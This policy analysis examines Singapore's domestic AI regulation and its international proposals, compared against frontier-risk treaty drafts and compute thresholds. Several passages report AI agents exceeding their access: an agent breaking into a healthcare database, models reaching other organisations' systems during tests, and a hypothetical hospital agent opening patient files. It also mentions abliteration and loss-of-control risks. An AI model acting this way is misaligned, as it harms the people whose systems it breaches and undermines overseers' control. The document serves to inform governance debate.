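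Xinhua describes the AI guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) as "supervisory expectations", while Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) calls them expectations that firms "must meet". Both descriptions are fair. Breaching a MAS guideline is not in itself an offence and brings no civil penalty, but MAS can consider a bank's compliance when assessing its risk. MAS also licenses and inspects banks, so a sensible bank will treat the guidelines as close to compulsory.

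This makes them much stronger than the AI Verify checklist, even though neither is law. It also affects how to read a Singapore treaty draft, because Singapore's officials are used to mild wording backed by a powerful regulator. Similar wording in a treaty would work only if the treaty's own institution had some power over developers, and no international body has the power over OpenAI that MAS has over a bank in Singapore.

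### What prompts a law

In October 2025 MDDI told parliament that broad laws, such as those on personal data and broadcasting, cover many AI risks and that "targeted interventions" deal with specific ones. Its example of one already in force was the election law. In July 2026 MDDI cited the same law as a case where existing measures had fallen short. The table shows whether each of four possible reasons for legislating applies to the binding rules and to frontier models.

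| Subject | Defined harm | Responsible party | How someone identifies a breach | Threat to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online falsehoods | False statements that damage the public interest | Poster or platform | A minister decides, subject to appeal | Often |
| Election content | Realistic fakes of candidates | Publisher or platform | The Returning Officer judges the content | Yes |
| Online safety | 13 listed harms | Poster, administrator or platform | The commission or a court considers the victim's case | Rarely |
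| Critical systems | Disruption of essential services | Owner of the system | Audits and incident reports | Yes |
| Data centres | Heavy use of energy and other resources | Operator in Singapore | Capacity in megawatts, then licence terms | Rarely |
| Frontier models | Clear for cyberattacks, vague for loss of control | Developer, usually abroad | No agreed test | Increasingly |

Every existing binding law on technology in Singapore addresses a defined harm and has a responsible party that Singapore can reach. A threat to the state probably speeds up legislation, but it can't be essential, because the online safety law mostly helps private individuals.

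In February 2026 MDDI gave immature testing standards as a reason not to make AI safeguards compulsory, yet the election law is binding and contains no technical test. Instead, an official judges whether the public would believe a video. Singapore seems comfortable with that kind of judgment when the content already exists and the remedy is to take it down. But nobody can tell whether an unreleased model would help someone attack a hospital just by looking at it.

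The government does not always wait for harm to occur before it legislates. Teo explained the election law by citing "concerns" about how AI could affect fairness, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). The law minister, Edwin Tong, said in July 2026 that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, and gave fake news and cybercrime as examples (CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026)). Teo said in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)* (2025) that governments know the consequences of acting too late on misinformation, online harms and scams, and should try not to repeat the mistake with AI agents. That is a good argument for legislating early on frontier models, though she was not announcing a law.

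The case for such a law grew stronger in 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked into a national healthcare database in Australia, the first known case of AI breaking into a government network (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). Singapore's government agencies had reported no attack by an unsupervised agent as of October, but the harm is now concrete enough to write into a statute, at least for cyberattacks.

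Responsibility is harder to assign, because a developer, the company that deploys the model and a malicious user may all contribute to the same accident, and a model can produce a harmful answer even after everyone has taken reasonable care. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether this called for strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, MDDI replied that courts could apply existing contract and tort law, and agreed to study whether there were gaps. Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore has no product liability laws, so a victim can't use one to sue a model's maker.

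Distance is another obstacle. Singapore can fine a social media company with an office and advertisers in the country, but it has much less power over a laboratory that trains a model in California and publishes it for anyone to download. Teo said in October that malicious users could get around companies' safeguards by using openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). A Singapore statute could do little about that, but a treaty binding the developers' home governments might help.

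### No announced duties on AI developers

From September to November 2026, no ministry statement or reported parliamentary reply announced a planned legal duty on AI developers, although there were several opportunities to do so. On 8 September, for example, Cassandra Lee, an MP, asked whether the government would require companies to disclose basic facts about AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare, given that IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots were voluntary. MDDI (2026) referred her to the general considerations in its July reply and announced no requirement.

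A month later, after the Australian breach, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations applied to AI agents. "We are reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks", he added. MDDI had used the same words in October 2025. The framework for agents had come out between the two statements, but after a year the review had produced only guidance and no statute.

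The other official projects of these months were about different subjects. The data centre law covers facilities, not models. The law ministry and the intellectual property office consulted on AI and intellectual property from 26 August to 22 October (Allen & Gledhill, *MinLaw and IPOS seek feedback on AI and Singapore's IP regime*, 2026).

The strongest sign that this could change is the Singapore government's promise, in the May 2026 update to its national AI strategy, to keep "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation", meaning one law for AI across all sectors. In January 2025, Allen and colleagues saw no indication that such a law was coming soon. The government also wrote in the update that it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", but finds it useful to test its assumptions with voluntary frameworks first. It gave no date for a decision.

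### The interests of a country that uses foreign models

Singapore could favour stricter rules in a treaty than at home because it uses the most capable models but doesn't build them. After a US order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, an MP asked how Singapore would secure its access to frontier AI. MDDI (2026) replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape that access, and that Singapore would spread its risk by working with several providers. It was not trying to catch up by building its own frontier model.

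A strict duty on frontier developers would place little burden on Singapore. American and Chinese companies would do most of the work of complying, while Singapore would get safer models and better information about them. Singapore does have developers to protect. A national programme produced SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, and the local company Sea builds models for its shopping platform. But a treaty with a high capability threshold would not cover either. A Singapore draft might therefore define frontier models narrowly and place strict duties on the developers of the few that qualify.

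The counter-argument is that Singapore wants these same developers' money and goodwill. According to the strategy update, Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations and infrastructure by 2028, and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029. OpenAI helped build the chatbot that guides citizens to government services. A government with these ties may hesitate to propose letting inspectors block a release. In its reply on access, MDDI also says that Singapore argues internationally for an "open" AI ecosystem, which fits poorly with strict limits on who may release what.

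The desire for investment explains Singapore's soft rules at home better than it would explain a soft treaty, because a company gains little by putting its next office elsewhere if it faces the same duty in its home market. Companies could still object, and ministers who had spent years courting them would probably listen. If Singapore acted on interest alone, it would probably push hardest for duties that help users and put little burden on developers, such as incident reporting and shared test results, and be more cautious about bans on release.

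## What Singapore has proposed internationally

Before 2025, Singapore contributed mostly guidance to international AI policy, much of it adapted from documents it already used at home. In autumn 2026 its ministers began to talk about verification, an auditing body and a treaty. Nothing Singapore has proposed so far is binding, so its proposals differ mainly in content and in how definite they are.

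### Guidance for export

In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a mapping between AI Verify and the institute's AI risk framework. It matches items in the two documents, so a company that has done the AI Verify checks can see how much of the American framework it has covered. That saves paperwork for firms in both countries. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither government took on any obligations by publishing the mapping.

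ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, from February 2024, is more revealing, because it is the closest Singapore has come to drafting a text for other governments. Singapore led the work on it and chaired the meeting of digital ministers that endorsed it. The guide's advice to companies falls under the same four headings as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of operations, and communication with stakeholders. The guide is voluntary and prohibits no use of AI. ASEAN had ten members at the time and usually decides by consensus, so Singapore might not have got a binding text even if it had wanted one. Still, its officials started from their domestic framework when they wrote for the region.

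Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* that September. It collects the experience of governments with few specialists and little money, and its advice has no legal content. Its readers matter more than its form because they belong to the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 countries that Singapore founded in 1992, and a Singapore resolution at the UN would need many of their votes.

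### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025, a week before the country's general election. The date suited scientists because Singapore was hosting a machine-learning conference with some 8,500 participants (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, 2025). According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, by IMDA officials, more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, including researchers, policymakers and business leaders.

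They divided the research into three areas, which MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* lists as follows:

- **Development** is about creating trustworthy AI systems. One problem here is how to state exactly what a system should do, so that its developer can check that it does it.
- **Assessment** is about evaluating a system's risks, for example with reliable tests for dangerous capabilities.
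- **Control** is about monitoring a system after deployment and intervening, for example by noticing that an agent has exceeded its instructions and stopping it.

These are the right subjects for a treaty on frontier models. Inspectors can't verify much without good methods of assessment, and a duty to keep AI under human control means little if nobody knows how to do it. But the *Singapore Consensus* sets research priorities and places no duties on anyone. Its contributors met to agree on a scientific agenda and had no mandate to commit their governments or employers. The consensus is also only among those who took part, whereas in diplomacy "consensus" usually means that no state objected.

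The *Singapore Consensus* could have gone a little further without making law, by asking governments to promise money or developers to hold back certain systems until researchers had solved certain problems. It did neither. At the government roundtable that MDDI summarised, participants acknowledged it as an important document for future discussions, which is a minimal form of recognition, and talked about practical next steps, including impact assessments and incident reporting.

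Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including frontier developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus* again sets research priorities.

Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, warned that countries may come to rely on AI systems they don't control and can't fully inspect. After a serious failure, policymakers might not know how the system worked, or even how someone had decided who could use it. More research would help with only part of that problem, because a government also needs a right of access when a developer won't let it inspect a model.

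### The Call for Control

Lawrence Wong put his name to something firmer on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch, and two more countries had joined by late October. It is one page long. In the version that the President of the Republic of Finland published, the leaders make a separate request to each of three groups:

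| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks |
| Governments and regional organisations | Develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
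| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |

It's odd that the document uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies. If the leaders wanted governments to require testing by law, they could have addressed the request to governments. As written, a company could comply by adding a compulsory test to its own safety protocol, and its board could delete the test a year later. The leaders may well have meant something stronger, but the wording doesn't commit them to it.

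The *Call for Control*'s request for independent evaluation is firmer than anything Singapore asks for at home. Someone other than the developer would do the testing, with enough access to do it properly.

The word "explore" matters most in the proposal for a UN institution, because a state can explore an idea for years and then drop it. "Enable verification" is also ambiguous, since it could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or publishing methods for national authorities to use. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would give governments a fixed point at which they must start talking, but it would not stop the model's release.

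Garekar described this as a demand for binding oversight, but the text does not contain the word "binding". Her description is an understandable reading of "mandatory" and "verification", though it goes further than the text does. The document is a political statement that no parliament will ratify, and a government that ignored all three requests would break no law. Singapore's signature is therefore good evidence that it is willing to discuss verification, but weaker evidence that it wants binding rules.

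Wong used gentler words when he announced that he had joined. In a social media post, he wrote that AI "must always remain under human control" and that countries must find "practical ways to build common ground", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Much disagreement remained, and on the same day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a hoax.

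### The September speech at the UN

A year before he raised the idea of a convention, Vivian Balakrishnan gave AI only a modest place in Singapore's annual statement to the General Assembly. According to a United Nations summary, he presented AI mainly as a help for peacekeeping and humanitarian work, and said it "requires guardrails" so that people use it responsibly. In his statement of 26 September 2026, by contrast, he warned of autonomous systems escaping control, rogue actors building biological weapons, and widespread political and economic disruption. At the Asia Society the day before, he had said that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI's kill switch "is fooling you", IANS reported.

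Despite this, Singapore's foreign minister doesn't want to stop AI development. "It is too late to call for a halt," he told the assembly, citing superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Nine days earlier, AsiaOne had reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were calling for slower development, which is more restraint than the minister sought. A treaty drafted by Singapore is very unlikely to contain the moratorium that some frontier-risk advocates want.

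His actual requests, as Garekar reports them, were these:

- rigorous testing and evaluation of models before deployment
- clear limits on what autonomous systems may do
- ways to intervene when a system misbehaves
- rules that all countries understand in the same way
- possibly a new institution to set common technical standards
- an approach that gives every state a meaningful stake

This would make a reasonable outline for a treaty. It has no definitions, numbers or deadlines, which is normal for a 20-minute speech that also covered other world affairs. The speaker mentioned the framework convention as one of the options that states should explore.

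Balakrishnan compared AI safeguards to what lets people drive fast cars safely: brakes, shared rules, traffic lights, insurance, norms of behaviour and seat belts. Drivers must stop at a red light, but if they ignore a norm of behaviour, they only annoy other drivers. One could therefore use the comparison to defend either a strict treaty or a weak one.

Balakrishnan's two models for an institution also differ widely in their power over states. The International Telecommunication Union mainly produces technical standards, most of them voluntary, although its rules on the use of radio frequencies are binding. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes standards too, but it is better known for sending inspectors to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Balakrishnan cited both for their work on common technical standards. An AI agency that copied only this part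 of the nuclear agency's work would have little power over developers. The title of his proposed convention includes the word "safeguards", which is what nuclear diplomats call the inspection system. Singapore's ministers use the word for almost any protective measure, however, so the title is weak evidence that he wants inspections.

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, had been more specific in Singapore two days before the speech. He wanted countries to agree on three practical matters, according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026). The first was credible and consistent evaluation, especially of models that can help with advanced cyber operations or biological research, or act on their own. The second was the point at which extra safeguards should begin, once an evaluation shows a model has crossed an important capability threshold.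 The third was incident reporting, with channels between countries that stay open even when competition is intense.

Tan also gave examples of safeguards. Developers could restrict access to dangerous capabilities, limit which tools and systems a model can reach, keep logs, test attempts to get around the protections, and make sure that an operator can step in. These are precise enough that a drafter could turn most of them into treaty articles. The thresholds are the main novelty, because Singapore's domestic framework has none. But Tan said the aim is "not to make every country regulate AI in the same way". States could agree on where a threshold lies and still disagree on whether a company that crosses it has to do anything.

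### An auditing body, then a voluntary pilot

At an event held by the bank DBS on 12 October, Wong called for an independent global body to govern AI, the most demanding suggestion of the autumn. The body could audit AI systems and progressively tighten the requirements on them, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026).

An auditor of this kind would score much higher on delegation than anything in Singapore's own rules, and it could keep a treaty's list of tests up to date. If states created it by treaty and obliged developers to cooperate, its requirements would be binding. If companies instead volunteered for audits, as they do with AI Verify, stricter requirements could leave no company willing to be audited.

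At a cybersecurity conference in Singapore on 13 October, several countries met Anthropic and OpenAI behind closed doors and asked them to report AI-driven attacks and breaches sooner, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. K. Shanmugam, the minister for national security, said governments need to know what has happened in real time. He had also met Google and Amazon. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said, in AsiaOne's report, and countries "have to work with them".

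In the same conversation, Shanmugam compared cutting-edge AI security tools to powerful weapon systems, which governments don't allow just anyone to have. The comparison is an argument for legal control over access to AI, but his government otherwise favours an open AI ecosystem. For the moment, though, he could only ask companies for help, because he had no legal means to compel them.

Two days later, Balakrishnan told the conference that a handful of powerful states and technology companies must not monopolise the rules, and called for "a new compact" between governments, companies and the wider international community. *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) also reports his argument that agreement is still possible in a divided world. His evidence was the UN working group on the security of information technology, which Singapore chaired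 from 2021 to 2025. The group reached consensus even though its members included the United States, China and Russia. But the UN's norms of state behaviour in cyberspace are voluntary, so the precedent is better evidence that Singapore can secure an agreement than that the agreement would be binding.

The only proposal with operating details came on 28 October, when Wong suggested the incident-reporting pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. In outline, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and the details to record for each, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports. After a trial, they would identify the practical difficulties and decide whether a broader arrangement made sense.

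EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which draws on remarks from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that participation and adoption would be voluntary and that the exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities. Those sensitivities are legitimate, but a developer or ministry could also cite them to keep an embarrassing failure quiet, so much would depend on who decides whether a report is too sensitive to share.

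Most reporting rules apply to the companies that build AI, but Wong wants the scheme to collect reports from governments, businesses and others that use it. Users see failures that developers never hear about, including near misses that no existing rule would require anyone to report. For example, a hospital could report that its AI agent had tried to open patient files it had no reason to read, even if a staff member had stopped it in time. The weakness is that the hospital would often not know why the agent did it. Only the developer could investigate that, and the pilot would not require it to.

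Wong, like Teo before him, used aviation as his model. Under the rules of the international civil aviation treaty, states must investigate accidents and serious incidents. Some countries also run voluntary schemes in which pilots and controllers report near misses in confidence, usually with some protection from punishment. Wong seems to have borrowed from the voluntary schemes. They work well partly because people who admit mistakes don't fear for their licences, but they also operate alongside a compulsory system, which AI does not yet have at the international level.

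In their joint statement, Finland and Norway promised an expert-level process among interested countries to consider ways of improving AI safety and security. They gave no timetable and did not announce that the pilot would go ahead. AsiaOne reported that Wong had advised the signatories to organise their cooperation in separate workstreams and build on existing efforts, so the pilot may become one of those workstreams.

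### The Paris Declaration

Twelve days after Wong's proposal, a partly different group of leaders signed a longer text in Paris. One count of the signatories is six countries and ten companies, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The countries it lists are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

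Singapore is not on the list, and the declaration gives no reason for any country's absence, so this does not show that Singapore objected to the contents. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the *Call for Control* signed in Paris, and Germany, Australia and Denmark were also among those that did not. The European Commission is missing as well.

The declaration is still a useful comparison because it covers many of the same topics in more detail. Its signatories make three kinds of commitments.

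They will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will also create a public repository, which could hold test methods, benchmarks and results.

On responsibility, the developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, known limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which someone alters an openly available model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

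The signatories commit to sharing reports and early warnings. They see value in a common classification of incidents and in exploring whether they need a new mechanism for cooperation. Governments will also offer secure channels for whistleblowers. None of the Singapore ministers mentioned such channels in the reported parts of their autumn speeches.

The declaration is weaker than the *Call for Control* in two respects. Its language on independent evaluation contains several loopholes, whereas the *Call for Control* asks for mandatory tests and sufficient access. It also leaves oversight to "competent national authorities" and creates no new international institution. It promises strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that these authorities have established or recognised, so the promise would require nothing of frontier models in a country whose government had recognised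 no standards for them.

Its great advantage is that companies signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI have publicly promised to do specific things, whereas no company signed the *Call for Control*. If Balakrishnan's "new compact" between governments and technology companies is ever written down, it could look a lot like this.

Wong's pilot would fit easily into the Paris plan for information sharing. Both depend on an agreed classification of incidents and leave the permanent arrangement for later. The Paris signatories focus on serious incidents and warning signs that companies and governments know about, so reports from ordinary users would add to the information shared.

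### Binding rules or voluntary stages?

This record could mean either that Singapore has started to move towards binding international rules, or that it is applying its usual voluntary, step-by-step method and calling it a "convention". The table lists what each step contains and how much power it would give to an outside body.

| Step | Legal form | Most demanding content | Power for an outside body |
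|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify mapping, 2023 | Technical document | Matching items in two voluntary frameworks | None |
| ASEAN guide, 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Advice to companies | None |
| Small-states playbook, 2024 | Advice | Suggestions for governments | None |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 and 2026 | Research agenda | Research on testing and control | None |
| *Call for Control*, 21 September 2026 | Political statement | Mandatory testing, in companies' own protocols | Some, if states create the institution |
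| UN speech, 26 September 2026 | National statement | Limits on autonomous systems | Setting standards, perhaps more |
| Wong at DBS, 12 October 2026 | Speech | Requirements that tighten over time | Auditing |
| Incident pilot, 28 October 2026 | Proposal for a voluntary scheme | Exchange of reports | None |

The case for a real change is that Singapore's proposals became much more demanding within a few weeks. Its government had no need to mention a convention at the UN if it was happy with guidance, and a year earlier its foreign minister had offered only a line about guardrails. Independent evaluation, capability thresholds and an international auditor all go beyond what Singapore asks of companies at home. The change also fits its interests as a country that depends on foreign models, which Teo described in May, before the autumn statements. The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke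 into real systems, also gave ministers a good reason to change their minds.

Singapore's most demanding proposals are also its vaguest. Ministers have mentioned a treaty, an auditor and limits on autonomous systems, but they haven't said who would be bound, by what, or from when. The only scheme with a procedure, which is also the most recent, is voluntary and has no role for an outside body. If Singapore were moving steadily towards binding rules, its proposals would probably get firmer as they got more detailed, but so far they have become less firm.

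The incident pilot starts with the same steps as the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which has not yet led to a legal duty. There is no obvious reason why an international pilot would lead to one sooner.

But rules developed in stages can become binding. A framework convention works in stages, and the stages can be short. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few specific duties, but two years later states added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. Wong's auditor would also work in stages, tightening requirements progressively, and the word "requirements" implies that companies would have to comply.

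On balance, the staged method explains more of the record, because it accounts for both the ambitious speeches and the modest pilot. It seems likely that Singapore's ministers want some binding rules eventually but haven't decided when, or how much to ask of developers. If they had to draft a treaty now, its firmest articles would probably cover incident reporting and a new institution, with testing and limits on autonomous systems left to later protocols. If Singapore proposed a resolution asking the General Assembly to open negotiations, or set an end date for the pilot, that would be good evidence that it wants to move faster than this.

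## The binding obligations sought by frontier-risk advocates

The firmest parts of a Singapore draft would probably be incident reporting and a new institution, which are among the milder things that frontier-risk advocates want. Many of them also want governments to make developers test their models or get permission before training them. The strictest proposal would ban training models as large as some that companies were already giving away in 2025.

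### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Advocates want binding rules partly because they doubt that companies keep voluntary ones. The best evidence concerns eight promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations.

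In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the promises, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise, so leaks and news reports didn't count.

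The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision. The average score on this promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

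These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so some of those with zeros may guard them well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which a frontier treaty would certainly cover, so the average understates how well the most relevant companies scored.

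The study is more damaging to the White House's design of the promises. Nobody had arranged to monitor them, and the wording was often too vague for an outsider to tell what would count as success. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable.

Nobody appears to have repeated this scoring in 2026, and the newer evidence is patchy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that wants legislation, alleges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within a year developers "backslid on safety commitments" and reinterpreted requirements they had set themselves. This is an accusation rather than a measurement. Anthropic, however, refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department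 of War, which shows that a company can keep to a limit even when that puts a large contract at risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international prohibitions, cites the refusal as a sign of progress.

Competition would be a problem for voluntary limits even if every company were honest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) supports the idea but argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, so voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them."

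### Four proposals

The *Global Call*, which began in September 2025, urges governments to agree on prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers could continue work on models above a training-compute threshold unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

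A third text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It contains a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes US law rather than a treaty, but its reporting duty is more exact than those in the other three. A treaty could oblige its members to pass a similar law. The ARI row in the table also draws on the group's separate list of principles for federal rules.

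| Proposal | Who has the duty | Trigger | Main duty | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call* | States, then companies under national law | A system or use on an agreed list | Don't build or use it | National regulators and an international technical body | Severe national penalties |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States, developers and cloud providers | Training compute above a level that safety institutes choose | Accept audits, and pause if the risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes, accredited auditors, perhaps international inspectors | The state must stop the work, but the proposal lists no penalty for a state that doesn't |
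| Scher and colleagues | States, for everyone in their territory | 10²² operations for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Don't train larger models, and keep AI chips in monitored sites | A technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, in the extreme, pre-emptive action |
| ARI | Developers that the US law covers | Each quarter, any material change, and public release | Report on automated AI research, and pass testing before release | Federal agencies | Federal penalties |

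The *Global Call* is the least precise of these. Its organisers don't endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include prohibiting AI control over nuclear launches, AI systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of them, and systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Developers already use AI to write much of their code, so a treaty would have to define "significantly" and settle whether a manager's general approval counts as authorisation.

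No negotiations are under way, so states will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. However, the campaign has reached diplomats from more than twenty countries. It held one of its workshops in Singapore, and Singaporean representatives have attended its events.

The MIRI draft is much more exact. It limits both training and hardware, and each limit makes the other easier to enforce. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used by AI companies, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the training ban begins. To reach that level sooner, a developer with only unmonitored chips would have to secretly link several groups together, which the draft also forbids.

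The draft gives most of the power to the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites within 24 hours, would require consensus on the council. Either country could therefore apparently block an inspection on its own soil, although the other would still have its intelligence services. Singapore would have to obey these rules without a vote on the council, at least until the two powers admitted it. Vivian Balakrishnan has objected to powerful states monopolising the rules, as these two would under the draft.

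The penalties are also unusual. Scher and colleagues would let members take "drastic actions" against a project that threatened to create superintelligence. They justify this by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and say such actions may have to be pre-emptive. Many governments would probably refuse to sign the treaty because of that article alone.

### From incident reports to a halt

Reporting is the least restrictive demand because a company can comply and still build whatever it likes. Under the ARI blueprint, developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures about how far they have automated their own AI research and how people oversee it, and would report material changes within four business days. Lawrence Wong's pilot would collect reports of failures and near misses, whereas ARI wants governments to know about a dangerous trend before anything has gone wrong.

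Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to be required to report incidents, and citizens to be able to. Their reason is partly political, since people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. People who are wary of heavier rules also support mandatory reporting. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting duties and whistleblower protection as steps governments can take now "without creating significant barriers to innovation".

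AI Verify's toolkit examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Scholefield and colleagues propose more intrusive mandatory testing, in which public-sector testers would also see some or all of the model's inner workings at intervals during development. With the fullest access, testers can retrain a model to find out what it will do without its usual restraints. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management, which usually involves less sensitive information.

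Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of who should have to prove what under a duty to test. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The conditional treaty follows the second view, since developers would have to convince the safety institutes that a model's risks were acceptable. The institutes could demand a safety case, a structured argument of the kind nuclear operators make. The US nuclear regulator aims for a reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. It's hard to see how an AI developer could calculate a comparable figure for loss of control today.

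Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it acts. The *Global Call*'s organisers want national regulators to license advanced systems. An earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would require a licence for large training runs. Cloud companies could refuse to serve developers without one. The proposal would also have an international organisation certify states, not companies, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Licensing can be permissive in practice, because a regulator could approve every application.

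A treaty can make a capability threshold stricter by requiring development to stop when a model crosses it. OpenAI already says that if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI can rewrite its own rule, so advocates want one that it can't change.

Most treaty proposals use compute as a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can measure it. The table gives thresholds from the MIRI draft and the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

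| Training operations | Rule or proposal | What happens above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve the run |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | The developer needs a licence |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law classes the model as a "systemic risk" |
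| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's proposal | Ban, including for the joint laboratory |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | The developer must report to the government |

The advocates' limits on training compute are mostly lower than those in legislation. The lowest in the review, from Miotti and Wasil, is 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the American figure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit in the MIRI draft. Under that draft, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another one as large. Developers also couldn't modify an existing model with more than 10²³ operations of further training.

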